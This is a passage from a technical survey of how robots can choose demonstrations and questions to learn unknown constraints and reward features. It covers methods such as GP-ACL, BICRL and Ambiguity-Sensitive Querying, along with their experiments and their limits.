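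The active rule often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked all three goals but left the rest of the maze open, the simulated demonstrator moved at random. This gave the learner new information, that all reachable cells were equally good. Similar random behaviour in the jail had given it no information.

A real person in a maze with no solution might search for a gap in the wall, wait beside the nearest goal or give up. A learner that expects random wandering could then infer that the person likes the cells where they spent the most time. The mazes that are most informative in simulation may therefore be the ones where human demonstrations are most misleading. A learner that works with people could leave out unsolvable mazes, but it would then have a less varied set to choose from.

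## Asking for demonstrations that run up against an unknown constraint

A learner can also choose a start and a goal to find out where a constraint lies. Suppose a robot arm has to work around an object whose shape it doesn't know. A demonstration that stays well clear of the object shows only that the states along the path are permitted. A demonstration that bends around the object as closely as possible also shows where the edge is.

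A demonstration that runs up against an unknown constraint is like a string pulled taut between two pins with a post in the way. The string runs straight until it meets the post, follows the post's edge, and then runs straight again. Someone who sees only the string can locate the part of the edge it touches and tell which side of the string the post is on. A point where a demonstration lies on a constraint's boundary is called a tight point.

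*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Qiu, Chiu and Chou, presents GP-ACL, a method that requests demonstrations likely to touch the constraint boundary where the learner knows least about it. To their knowledge, it is the first active method for inferring constraints in continuous state spaces.

### Finding the tight points

GP-ACL takes its test for tight points from *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021). The demonstrator minimises a cost c that the learner knows. In the GP-ACL experiments, c is the sum of squared distances between successive positions, which favours short, smooth paths. The path must obey known constraints, such as the robot's dynamics, and one unknown constraint, g ≤ 0, where g is positive inside the obstacle, zero on its boundary and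 negative in the permitted region.

A path is locally optimal if no small permitted change would lower its cost. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe such a path:

- The path obeys every constraint.
- Every constraint has a multiplier, which measures how hard the path presses against it. For an inequality such as g ≤ 0, the multiplier λ is never negative.
- The multiplier of an inequality is zero wherever the path is not exactly on that constraint's boundary.
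- At every step, the pull of the cost and the push of the constraints cancel out: ∇c + λ∇g + (terms for the known constraints) = 0.

To test a point, the learner sets λ to zero and uses a linear program to check whether the known constraints alone can balance the cost. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be contributing to the balance, so the point is tight. In a test with a simulated car, the check correctly found no tight points on one curved path, because the curve resulted from the car's dynamics.

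Suppose the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and the demonstrator can move freely in any direction. Three successive points of the path are (−0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The two squared distances add up to 0.80. Moving the middle point down to (0, 0.8) would lower the sum to 0.72, yet the demonstrator did not do this. The cost gradient at the middle point is

∇c = 2 × (2 × (0, 1) − (−0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0.8)) = (0, 0.8).

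No known constraint cancels this, so (0, 1) is a tight point. The balance also requires λ∇g = (0, −0.8), so the obstacle lies directly below. The learner can't separate λ from the length of ∇g, since doubling g and halving λ would fit the same path. It sets λ to 1 and recovers the direction of the boundary, but not how steeply g rises beyond it.

The test can miss tight points on flat stretches of the boundary, because a straight path is no evidence of a boundary beside it. In Chou and colleagues' car experiment, the few tight points they missed were on flat stretches.

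The bottom of a dent is harder still. At a tight point in the disc example, the cost pulls the path inwards because the midpoint between the two neighbouring points lies on the obstacle's side of the boundary. Inside a dent, the neighbouring points and their midpoint all lie on the open side, so a demonstrator who moves freely and minimises distance never presses against the bottom, wherever the path starts. A different task may make the demonstrator press there. In another example from Chou and colleagues, the demonstrator wipes a cup, and the cost pulls the wiper against the wall from both inside and outside. Four demonstrations were enough to recover the cup's shape almost exactly.

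### From tight points to a map with uncertainty

The learner now has boundary points and directions at scattered positions, and must estimate g everywhere else. GP-ACL does this with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. The GP is trained on the tight points, where g is zero, and the estimated gradients there. It assumes that nearby positions have similar values of g, and gives a mean and a standard deviation for g at every position.

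The GP's standard deviation grows with distance from the data. For a common choice of GP whose values typically change over a distance of 1, it is 1 before any data. After one observation with very little noise, it is 0.47 at a distance of 0.5 from that observation and 0.99 at a distance of 2.

A GP can model a constraint without assuming a particular kind of shape. Chou and colleagues compared a GP with an earlier method that builds obstacles out of boxes. They gave both methods 25 demonstrations of a quadrotor avoiding a tree-like obstacle. The GP's mean map wrongly marked 0.6 per cent of states as safe, compared with 14.9 per cent for a map made of six boxes.

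The standard deviation also lets a planner leave a wider margin where the map is uncertain. When Chou and colleagues marked a state as safe only if g was below zero by two standard deviations, the share of states wrongly marked safe fell to 0.004 per cent. But the share wrongly marked unsafe rose from 0.7 to 31 per cent, mostly far from the demonstrations. Requesting a well-placed demonstration could show that some of these states are safe.

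Demonstrations never enter an obstacle, so they provide no data about its interior. In a test with two box-shaped obstacles, the GP learned a hollow box. A planner that moves in small steps would still have to cross the wall to get inside, but a learner that chooses where a demonstration starts could pick a point in the interior.

### Choosing the start and the goal

Ideally, the learner would choose the demonstration whose tight points have the highest total variance under the GP. It can't calculate this directly because predicting the tight points requires knowing the constraint, so GP-ACL breaks the problem into steps.

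1. **Draw several possible maps.** Each is a complete function ĝ sampled from the GP, so each has its own version of the boundary.
2. **Find the most uncertain boundary point.** For each sampled map, the learner finds the point with ĝ = 0 where the GP's variance is highest.
3. **Choose starts and goals.** Two searches, one sideways and one straight through the obstacle, each look for a start and a goal that would make the demonstrator press against the boundary.
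4. **Request the demonstrations.** The learner extracts their tight points, retrains the GP and repeats. The default settings allow two rounds of requests.

The sideways search is meant for obstacles that bulge outwards at the chosen point. In the disc example, suppose the learner's sampled map is correct and the most uncertain boundary point is the top.

| Step of the sideways search | Result |
|---|---|
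| Most uncertain boundary point | (0, 1) |
| Move a little way into the obstacle | (0, 0.8) |
| Draw a line there at right angles to the gradient | the line y = 0.8 |
| Find how far the obstacle extends along the line | to x = −0.6 and x = 0.6 |
| Take the nearest safe point on each side | (−0.601, 0.8) and (0.601, 0.8) |

The straight path between these two points is 1.2 units long and cuts through the disc. The shortest permitted path goes over the top, is about 1.29 units long, and touches the boundary for almost its entire length. In three dimensions, the learner searches a plane instead of a line and follows the direction in which the obstacle extends furthest.

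The usefulness of the request depends on the accuracy of the sampled map. If the real obstacle ends at y = 0.75, the straight path is clear and the demonstration has no tight points. If it extends to x = 0.7 at that height, both requested points are inside it.

The other search handles boundaries that do not bulge outwards, such as the inside of a bucket. It looks for safe points along the gradient, so the line between them runs straight through the obstacle. If the chosen point is on the bucket's inner floor, one end of the demonstration will be just above the floor and the other just below the bucket. The demonstrator has to go up over the rim and down the outside. Because the type of boundary is unknown, the learner runs both searches for every sampled map.

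The argument about dents implies that a demonstrator who minimises distance will press against the rim and the outer edge but not the inner floor. The search should therefore produce tight points, as Qiu and colleagues expect, but these may not be at the uncertain point that prompted the request.

### Accuracy against random requests

Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a version that chooses its samples at random. They measured accuracy as the share of randomly chosen positions that the final map correctly classified as safe or unsafe, using 27,000 positions for the quadcopter and 2,500 for the other systems. The last column is the random method's error rate divided by GP-ACL's.

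| System | Obstacle | GP-ACL | Random | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9788 | 53 |
| Unicycle | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9912 | no GP-ACL errors |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.9956 | 0.9492 | 12 |
| Quadcopter | hourglass | 0.9919 | 0.9423 | 7 |
| Point robot, 2D | 1 | 0.9952 | 0.9900 | 2 |
| Point robot, 2D | 2 | 0.9960 | 0.9868 | 3 |
| Point robot, 2D | 3 | 0.9956 | 0.9652 | 8 |
| Point robot, 2D | rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 | 1.3 |
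| Point robot, 3D | three ellipsoids | 0.9914 | 0.9724 | 3 |

GP-ACL did better in every case, mostly because it made fewer mistakes near the boundaries. Both methods classified most of the obstacles' interiors correctly. The improvement was smallest on the rectangle. Its sides are flat, so a shortest path presses only against the corners, and choosing a better start can't change this.

Random requests are a weak baseline because many random pairs of points have a clear straight path between them, and demonstrations between those pairs contain no tight points. Some of GP-ACL's advantage may come from requesting paths that the obstacle blocks, regardless of where it blocks them. A baseline that chose blocked pairs without considering uncertainty would show how much the search for uncertain points adds.

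The accuracy figures also count both kinds of error equally, although marking an obstacle as safe is worse than avoiding some free space. Qiu and colleagues plot the two kinds in different colours but don't give separate totals.

The "high dimensions" in the title refer mainly to the robots. The quadcopter has a 12-dimensional state, but its obstacle is a three-dimensional shape. Only the seven-jointed robot arm had a high-dimensional constraint, and Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it, saying that a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. Their plots of the simulated arm and a real one show fewer errors for GP-ACL.

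An overall accuracy figure might not have been very informative for the arm anyway. The simulated obstacle is an ellipsoid in the space of joint angles. If its dimensions are in degrees and every joint can turn through a full circle, it fills about 0.2 per cent of the space, so a map with no obstacle would be about 99.8 per cent accurate.

### The safety test and its sign

A start or goal must pass two conditions. The sampled map must mark it as safe by a small margin δ, and the GP must give it at least a probability β of being safe. The December 2025 version of the paper writes these in equation 10 as

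ĝ(κ) ≤ −δ and Φ(m/s) ≥ β,

where κ is the position, m and s are the GP's mean and standard deviation there, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The second condition has the wrong sign. The main text defines a position as safe when g ≤ 0. If g is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability that the position is safe is Φ(−m/s). The printed expression, Φ(m/s), is the probability that it is unsafe. With β = 0.55, the printed condition would accept only positions that the GP considers more likely to be unsafe than safe.

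Reversing the definition of safe would not fix the error, because it would make the first condition wrong. The paper's appendix defines the obstacle as the region where g ≤ 0, but the formulas it lists are positive inside the obstacles, which agrees with the main text. The error is probably a misprint, because if the program had used the printed sign, many requested starts would have been inside obstacles, and the solver would have had no permitted path to find. Chou and colleagues used the correct form, the probability that g ≤ 0, in the earlier paper.

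Even with the sign corrected, the test is loose. The sideways search uses β = 0.55 for both points. The search through the obstacle uses 0.3 for the start and 0.55 for the goal, so it may request a start with a 70 per cent chance of being forbidden. If both points only just pass and the errors are independent, both are safe 30 per cent of the time in the sideways search and 17 per cent in the search through the obstacle. The program often treats the conditions as penalties traded off against the rest of the objective, so it may choose a point that fails the test.

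A forbidden start state wastes only computing time in simulation, but with a real arm the learner would be asking someone to start a demonstration in a collision. The person would presumably refuse, which would show that the state is forbidden, but GP-ACL has no way to learn from a refusal.

A stricter test would make the demonstrations less informative. In the disc example, suppose the mean map is correct, the standard deviation is 0.2, and g falls by 1 for each unit of distance along the line from the boundary. With β = 0.55, the points lie 0.025 units outside the disc, and the demonstration touches the boundary for 0.98 units. With β = 0.95, they lie 0.33 units outside, and the demonstration touches the boundary for only 0.49 units. The learner would see half as much of the boundary in each demonstration, but the person would rarely have to refuse.

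### Demonstrators who are not solvers

In these experiments, a program generated each demonstration by solving the optimisation problem that the learner assumed, with the same cost and dynamics. People don't move this way, and someone steering an arm past a vase will probably leave a gap. If the gap is always 10 centimetres, the path bends 10 centimetres from the vase, and the learner places the boundary there. The map then marks free space as forbidden, and more demonstrations from the same person will not correct it. A narrow but usable passage may disappear from the map.

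Unsteady movement makes some points look tight when they are not. If the middle of three points on a straight path is 0.01 units out of line, the cost gradient there is 0.04, and the exact test counts the point as tight. Ignoring small gradients would only partly help, because real contact can produce them too. In the disc example, real contact gave a gradient of 0.8, but if the demonstration had been recorded at points 0.1 units apart, the gradient would have been only 0.02, less than the 0.04 caused by the unsteady movement.

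Assuming the wrong cost function can also lead the learner to infer obstacles that don't exist, for example when a person takes a wide turn to avoid a draught. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) also uses the optimality of the demonstrations but can recover the cost together with the constraint. In some cases it can also identify regions guaranteed to be safe or unsafe. GP-ACL would need something similar to work with people whose costs are unknown.

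Another possible improvement is to minimise the imbalance in the KKT conditions rather than require it to be zero. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, does this for constraints with flat boundaries. In simulations, the inferred constraints were less conservative than a baseline's, with comparable safety guarantees.

When several people share a scene, whether one person's path is locally optimal depends on what the others do. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, extend the KKT approach to this case by assuming that no one could do better by slightly changing only their own path.

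### A posterior over forbidden states

Probabilistic methods make it easier to handle a demonstrator who makes mistakes. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) presents Bayesian inverse constrained reinforcement learning (BICRL), which infers a posterior over possible sets of constraints. BICRL can learn from suboptimal demonstrations, partial paths and even isolated actions, and it works with random transitions. The KKT test, by contrast, needs a whole locally optimal path and known, deterministic dynamics.

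BICRL, as Liu and colleagues describe it, treats a violation as a penalty of unknown size and uses MCMC sampling to infer the penalty together with the set of constrained states. Such a sampler generally makes a small change to its current guess, for example by marking one forbidden cell as allowed, and keeps the change with a probability that depends on how well the new guess explains the demonstrations. The share of samples in which a cell is forbidden estimates the probability that it is forbidden. The learner can also take the most probable set of constrained states, and it can use the posterior from one run as the prior for the next.

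Papadimitriou and colleagues give active learning as one of the main uses of this posterior. The most obvious rule, requesting a demonstration near the cell whose status is most uncertain, is not enough. Suppose cell Z is forbidden with probability 1/2. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 (the reliability coefficient, not the safety threshold in GP-ACL), loses 1 per step, and can either cross Z or go round it. If Z is forbidden, the demonstrator always goes round.

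| Route through Z, compared with the way round | Chance of crossing Z if it is allowed | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps shorter | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Same length | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 steps longer | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The learner is equally uncertain about Z in each row, but it learns 15 times as much in the first as in the last. The best start is one from which the demonstrator would gain a lot by crossing Z, which is the grid version of a path pressed against an obstacle. The middle row differs from the KKT case, where a route gives no evidence if it is no longer than the one through the boundary. Here the demonstrator chooses at random between equally good routes, so evidence that Z is forbidden builds up gradually if the demonstrator keeps going around it. A demonstrator who always went left out of habit would mislead this learner.

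BICRL has to compute a new policy for each set of constraints it considers, which takes a long time in large worlds. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in separate parts of the world and then combines them. They report that this version was accurate and computationally efficient.

### Exploring when the dynamics are unknown

GP-ACL can request a demonstration from any start state because it knows the dynamics and assumes that someone can place the robot there. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies a learner that can learn about a state only by visiting it. At each state it visits, the learner observes where its own action leads and which action the demonstrator would take, so by choosing where to explore it also chooses which states to ask about.

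The learner knows the reward. Like other methods that infer constraints from good demonstrations, it treats an avoided action as forbidden only if that action would have earned more reward. The formal definition by Yue and colleagues does not count a different path with the same reward as a violation. Their informal explanation says such a path must also break a constraint, which is too strong, since a demonstrator may simply pick one of two equally good paths.

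The error bound on the learner's estimate of an action's cost shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so halving the bound takes about four times as many visits. Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR) uses this bound as a reward, which sends the learner to states where the bound is largest. Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE) also uses the bound but explores only with policies that might be optimal. It rules out policies that clearly earn too little reward or incur too much cost, because errors in states that only those policies visit don't affect the final choice of policy.

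Yue and colleagues prove that BEAR brings the error in the expected total cost down to ε with a number of samples of order

σ² S A / ((1 − γ)² ε²),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The factor σ grows as the smallest non-zero difference in reward between an action and the demonstrator's choice gets smaller. If breaking a constraint would gain the demonstrator very little, the learner needs precise estimates to recognise that the demonstrator is avoiding something. Halving this difference roughly quadruples the bound.

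The bound is too large to use for planning. With 64 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, a smallest difference of 0.1 and ε = 1, it gives about 3 × 10¹¹ samples. PCSE's bound is never worse than BEAR's, and it is smaller if violations have much higher costs than permitted actions.

In four grid worlds where 5 per cent of actions were random, Yue and colleagues compared BEAR and PCSE with four standard exploration methods, including random exploration. All six reached similar performance, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. They also applied PCSE to a maze with continuous positions, where it inferred constraints from noisy observations.

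On two of the grids, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because the missing cells did not affect the demonstrator's best path. The guarantee allows for this because it covers the set of constraints that could explain the behaviour, not the true constraint itself. If the task later changes, the missing cells may lie on the new best path.

Exploration may also break the constraint. BEAR does not limit the cost it incurs while learning. PCSE does, but its limit is very loose at first. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, the initial limit is at least 40, although no policy can have an expected total cost above 10. The limit tightens as the estimates improve, so the risk is greatest early on. A robot that must avoid every violation could explore this way in a simulator, or it could have the demonstrator perform all the movements, as GP-ACL does.

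## Telling the demonstrator which feature is unclear

A learner that picks the start of a demonstration still leaves the person to guess which feature is unclear, but it could tell them. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright every time, but pass 10 centimetres from a laptop in one demonstration and 60 centimetres from it in the next. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations look the same in both cases.

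*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). The robot works out which features the demonstrations may have neglected, names them in a sentence, and requests new demonstrations that focus on them.

### A reliability coefficient for each feature

The usual Boltzmann model has a single coefficient β for how reliably the demonstrator picks good paths. ASQ gives each feature its own:

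P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i w_i φ_i(τ)).

The coefficient β_i measures how consistently the demonstrator attended to feature i, which has total φ_i(τ) and weight w_i. The demonstrations depend only on the product β_i w_i. If that product is close to zero, either the demonstrator is indifferent to the feature (w_i is near zero) or they neglected it (β_i is near zero).

A learner with one β for all features always infers that the person is indifferent, and its robot may then carry coffee right past the laptop. A feature can be unclear because the demonstrator didn't pay attention to it, but also because it is physically hard to control or because the demonstrator had no chance to show how to treat it, as may happen with an obstacle at the edge of the workspace.

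### From variance to a named feature

ASQ looks for neglected features in three steps.

1. **Measure the spread.** The robot computes the variance of each feature across the initial demonstrations. A small variance suggests that the demonstrator was controlling the feature.
2. **Work out what spread to expect.** A variance means little by itself, because features have different scales. For every subset of the features, the program simulates a demonstrator who attends to that subset and ignores the rest, and generates 20 demonstrations. It then draws 10 of the 20 at random, computes each feature's variance, and repeats this 500 times. Each feature ends up with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who did not. Chi-squared distributions fit both approximately.
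3. **Compare the possible sets.** For each set U of features that the demonstrator may have neglected, the robot computes

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × Π_i P(variance of i | i neglected or attended, according to U),

and picks the most probable set.

The following numbers are invented. They assume 10 demonstrations and reference distributions that are scaled chi-squared distributions with nine degrees of freedom.

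| | Cup angle (degrees²) | Laptop distance (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance if attended | 4 | 9 |
| Average variance if neglected | 16 | 36 |
| Observed variance | 5 | 25 |
| Likelihood if neglected ÷ likelihood if attended | 0.13 | 23 |

If all four sets are equally likely beforehand, "laptop only" has a posterior probability of 85 per cent, "both" 11 per cent, "neither" 4 per cent and "cup only" less than 1 per cent. The robot therefore asks about the laptop. The 85 per cent is the probability that the demonstrator controlled the cup's angle but not the laptop distance, and the robot cannot tell from it whether they care about the laptop.

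ASQ can also use a language model to remove features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the distance to an apple. Merker and colleagues give GPT-5.2 the task description and the feature list, and ask whether each feature is necessary. They instruct the model to answer yes only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and no if this is unclear. This avoids pointless questions, but ASQ will never ask about the apple, even if the person has an unusual reason to protect it.

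Another reason for filtering, according to Merker and colleagues, is that the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature. This matters for step 2, where four features require 16 simulated demonstrators and eight require 256. It matters less for step 3, where the formula has one factor per feature. If the prior also treats the features independently, the robot can decide about each one separately. With equal priors, it would flag any feature whose ratio in the last row is above 1.

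A feature can vary widely across demonstrations even when the demonstrator paid attention to it and cares about it. Suppose a person insists on staying at least 30 centimetres from the laptop and considers anything beyond that equally good. Their demonstrations might pass at 35, 60 and 90 centimetres, which gives a high variance although they obeyed the limit every time. Someone who passes at 10 centimetres out of habit, by contrast, produces a low variance without thinking about the laptop. The test therefore works better for features that a person tries to maximise or minimise than for constraints.

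### Weighting the old and new demonstrations

Once the robot has picked a set of features, it fills in a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations. It then learns one set of reward weights from all the demonstrations, but uses different reliability coefficients (β) for the old and new ones. In the old demonstrations, the named features get a low β and the others a high one. The robot reverses this for the new demonstrations, because the person was concentrating on the named features.

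Suppose each path goes either near the laptop (feature value 0) or far from it (1). The person neglects the laptop in 10 initial demonstrations, and 5 of those paths go far from it. After the robot asks about the laptop, 4 of 5 new paths go far from it. If the learner pools all 15 paths with β = 1, it has 9 far paths and 6 near ones and estimates a weight of ln(9/6) ≈ 0.41. If it instead sets β to 0 for the laptop in the old demonstrations, only the new ones count, and the estimate is ln(4/1) ≈ 1.39. Likewise, if β is low for the cup in a demonstration about the laptop, a tilted cup there barely lowers the weight for keeping the cup upright.

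If the robot flags a feature that the demonstrations already made clear, it wastes good evidence. False alarms have the same effect when a robot edits its initial belief before asking for comparisons. If the robot fails to flag distance from the laptop as unclear, it never asks about it, and it takes the varying distances to mean that the demonstrator doesn't care.

### Simulated demonstrators

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ with a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee cup. Four features mattered: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. The simulated demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these, followed by up to five targeted ones. To score a learned reward, Merker and colleagues averaged the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, then normalised this average by the range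 of true rewards in the test set. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

One baseline picked random features for each new demonstration, and another picked random features once and kept them. An oracle was given the features the demonstrator had neglected. With one neglected feature, ASQ did better than both random baselines in all four cases and came close to the oracle. Its advantage was clear for the laptop, person and cup features. When the demonstrator neglected height above the table, the learned reward was already good before any targeted demonstration, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. With two neglected features, ASQ's advantage varied from pair to pair.

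The random baselines are easier to beat when there are more features. With one neglected feature out of four, a learner that picks a feature at random for each of five demonstrations has a 76 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once. Merker and colleagues also added four irrelevant objects, which lowers this chance to 49 per cent. When the language model filtered out irrelevant features, ASQ matched or beat the random baselines in every case. None of the baselines chose requests by expected information gain, so the simulations don't show how ASQ compares with the methods in earlier sections.

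The simulated demonstrators also fit ASQ's assumptions closely. Like the ones that produced the reference distributions, they either attended to a feature reliably or ignored it completely, whereas a real person's attention may drift within a single movement.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug. Each person taught it under three conditions, in an order that Merker and colleagues balanced across participants:

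- **Unguided:** the robot only asked for a demonstration.
- **Rollout:** the robot first carried out the movement it had learned so far, then asked for a demonstration.
- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

Each condition had two tasks, one where the unclear feature was distance to a person and one where it was distance to the laptop. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, 216 in total.

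| Condition | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | Seconds per demonstration | First choice of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 2 people |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 5 people |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 5 people |

Only the explanation improved the learned reward on average, and its advantage over each of the other conditions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The gain was small, about 2 per cent of the range of true rewards in the test set. The advantage over unguided demonstrations was about 4 per cent, partly because those demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse.

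The differences in workload, time and preference were not significant. Merker and colleagues had expected explanations to make teaching less demanding, but participants still had to move the same arm through the same motion the same number of times. All three average workload scores were low on a standard questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 100. Explanations could still save effort if they let people give fewer demonstrations, but the study fixed that number.

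Some participants liked being told where to direct their efforts, while others found it easier to watch the robot move and correct it. However, watching the robot was a poor way to learn which feature was unclear. Participants reported emphasising that feature in 15 of 24 tasks after watching, compared with 20 with no guidance and 23 with an explanation.

### How much of the gain came from the weights

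In the main comparison, the learner used separate reliability coefficients only in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues argue that this is justified because the robot told people what to attend to only in that condition. But this means the comparison tests the explanation and the coefficients together. When they gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the explanation condition's result fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as the other conditions. When they used the coefficients in every condition, the explanation condition still had the best result, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The study supports ASQ as a whole, but it doesn't establish that naming the feature led people to give better demonstrations.

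The reported comparisons leave out an intermediate learner, which could discount the old evidence about the laptop but treat new, unguided demonstrations as equally reliable on every feature. This is possible because the low β for the laptop in the old demonstrations depends on the robot's diagnosis, not on what it tells the person afterwards. Comparing ASQ with this learner would show more clearly what the explanation adds.

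The explanation changed how people moved. The features it did not name varied more between participants than in the unguided condition, as we would expect if people paid less attention to them. In the task about distance to a person, for example, the standard deviation of laptop distance was 3.4 times as large.

The named feature also varied more between participants. In the same task, its standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099, though its average hardly changed. Merker and colleagues attribute this to two readings of the robot's sentence. Some participants thought the robot wanted to see a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. Distance is a constraint in the first reading and something to maximise in the second. The sentence names the feature but not the kind of answer the robot expects. Merker and colleagues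 suggest adding a visualisation of the intended behaviour.

The study did not test whether the robot can detect what a particular person neglected, because everyone started from the same fixed set of initial demonstrations and the explanation always named the right feature. Participants also heard all four objectives in advance, with a reminder before each condition, so none of them had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop. The simulated demonstrators cared about all four features too. The experiments therefore show what happens when a person has neglected something they care about, but not whether ASQ would detect true indifference. To identify indifference, Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters and requesting a demonstration only if it does.

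### When attention should widen again

Naming a feature can also help when the robot asks for comparisons. In a later study by Merker and colleagues, the robot could tell people which feature to focus on. Doing this alone improved the learned reward about as much as editing the robot's initial belief did, and doing both worked best. Participants also found the questions easier to answer.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped over the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse. The simulated person judged each pair only by the named feature, so the answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. The method also limits the length of the weight vector to one. If the laptop's weight grows to 0.9, the other weights can have a combined length of at most √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, even if no answer suggested that they matter less. Merker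 and colleagues propose widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes more certain about the named feature, but they have not tested this. One participant had raised the same problem, unsure how much priority to give the named feature over everything else.

### Features that are not on the list

ASQ cannot ask about a feature it does not measure, and neither can a robot that asks about a fixed list of side effects. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) starts from a correction that the robot's known features cannot explain. Suppose the robot measures only the cup's angle and height, and the person pushes the arm away from the laptop without changing either. No weighting of those two features makes the new path better than the old one, so the push looks like a mistake to the robot.

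The robot detects a missing feature by estimating β from the correction. Suppose the pushed path is longer, so its return is 3 lower than the original path's under every weighting the robot considers. A person choosing between the two paths would pick the pushed one with probability 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1. The push therefore multiplies the odds of β = 0.1 over β = 1 by about nine. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that a feature is missing. A clumsy push also lowers the estimate, so the robot may look for a feature that doesn't exist.

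The robot then asks for a new kind of input called a feature trace. The person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily along the way, so every pair of states provides a comparison, and a trace with 20 states gives 190 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot adds the feature to its list and can now use the original push to update the reward.

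Bobu and colleagues report that this took less human input than learning a reward from demonstrations and raw states, and that the result generalised better. They still had to choose the network's inputs, training each feature on either positions or orientations, because the network picked up accidental correlations when it received both. They also suggest an active version in which the robot trains several networks and requests traces from states where the networks disagree. A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), lets a person teach several features one after another before giving demonstrations that show how to combine them.

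Language models can speed up the search for a missing feature. ALGAE, the method in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), has a language model propose a feature, learns a new reward that includes it, and checks whether that reward explains the demonstrations. If it doesn't, ALGAE repeats the cycle.

FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), works from corrections in ordinary language. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance to the laptop and write the code that measures it, broaden the feature to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. Demonstrations then determine the features' weights. In grid-world tests, FLEX and ALGAE both scored a perfect 1.00 when the robot needed only a new feature. When the task required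 all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE 0.69.

Twelve people also tried FLEX by typing corrections for a simulated arm, and they rated it above ALGAE for task performance and for understanding what they meant. They saw the desired movement next to the robot's, so errors were easier to spot than they would be at home. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it handles widely shared preferences but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. The filter in ASQ has a similar weakness.

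FLEX and the feature-trace method both depend on the person noticing that something is wrong, while ALGAE needs demonstrations that the current features fail to explain. None of the three can detect a missing feature before it affects behaviour. One bad run may be an acceptable way to discover a feature that concerns comfort, but when a safety constraint depends on the feature, the first sign that it is missing may be an accident, unless the person sees the behaviour in a simulator first.

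## What questions cost the person who answers

In the X and Y example, one demonstration from the new start would show which cells are forbidden, while yes-or-no questions would take 1.67 answers on average. The demonstration therefore requires fewer queries. But if a demonstration takes a minute and each answer takes a second, the person would spend less than two seconds on the questions on average.

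### Measuring the burden

Researchers often measure the burden on the demonstrator by counting queries, which is easy even when the demonstrator is simulated. With real people, they can also time the answers, measure workload with a questionnaire and check how many answers are wrong. Willingness to continue is harder to measure, but a person who stops answering provides no more information. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) note that people in their earlier work sometimes ignored a robot's questions, particularly ones they thought were bad.

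Cakmak and Thomaz timed three kinds of query while 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions of one kind:

- In a label query, it performed a movement and asked whether that was right.
- In a demonstration query, it moved its hand to a new position and asked the person to show the skill from there.
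- In a feature query, it asked about one aspect of the skill, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

| Query | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 |

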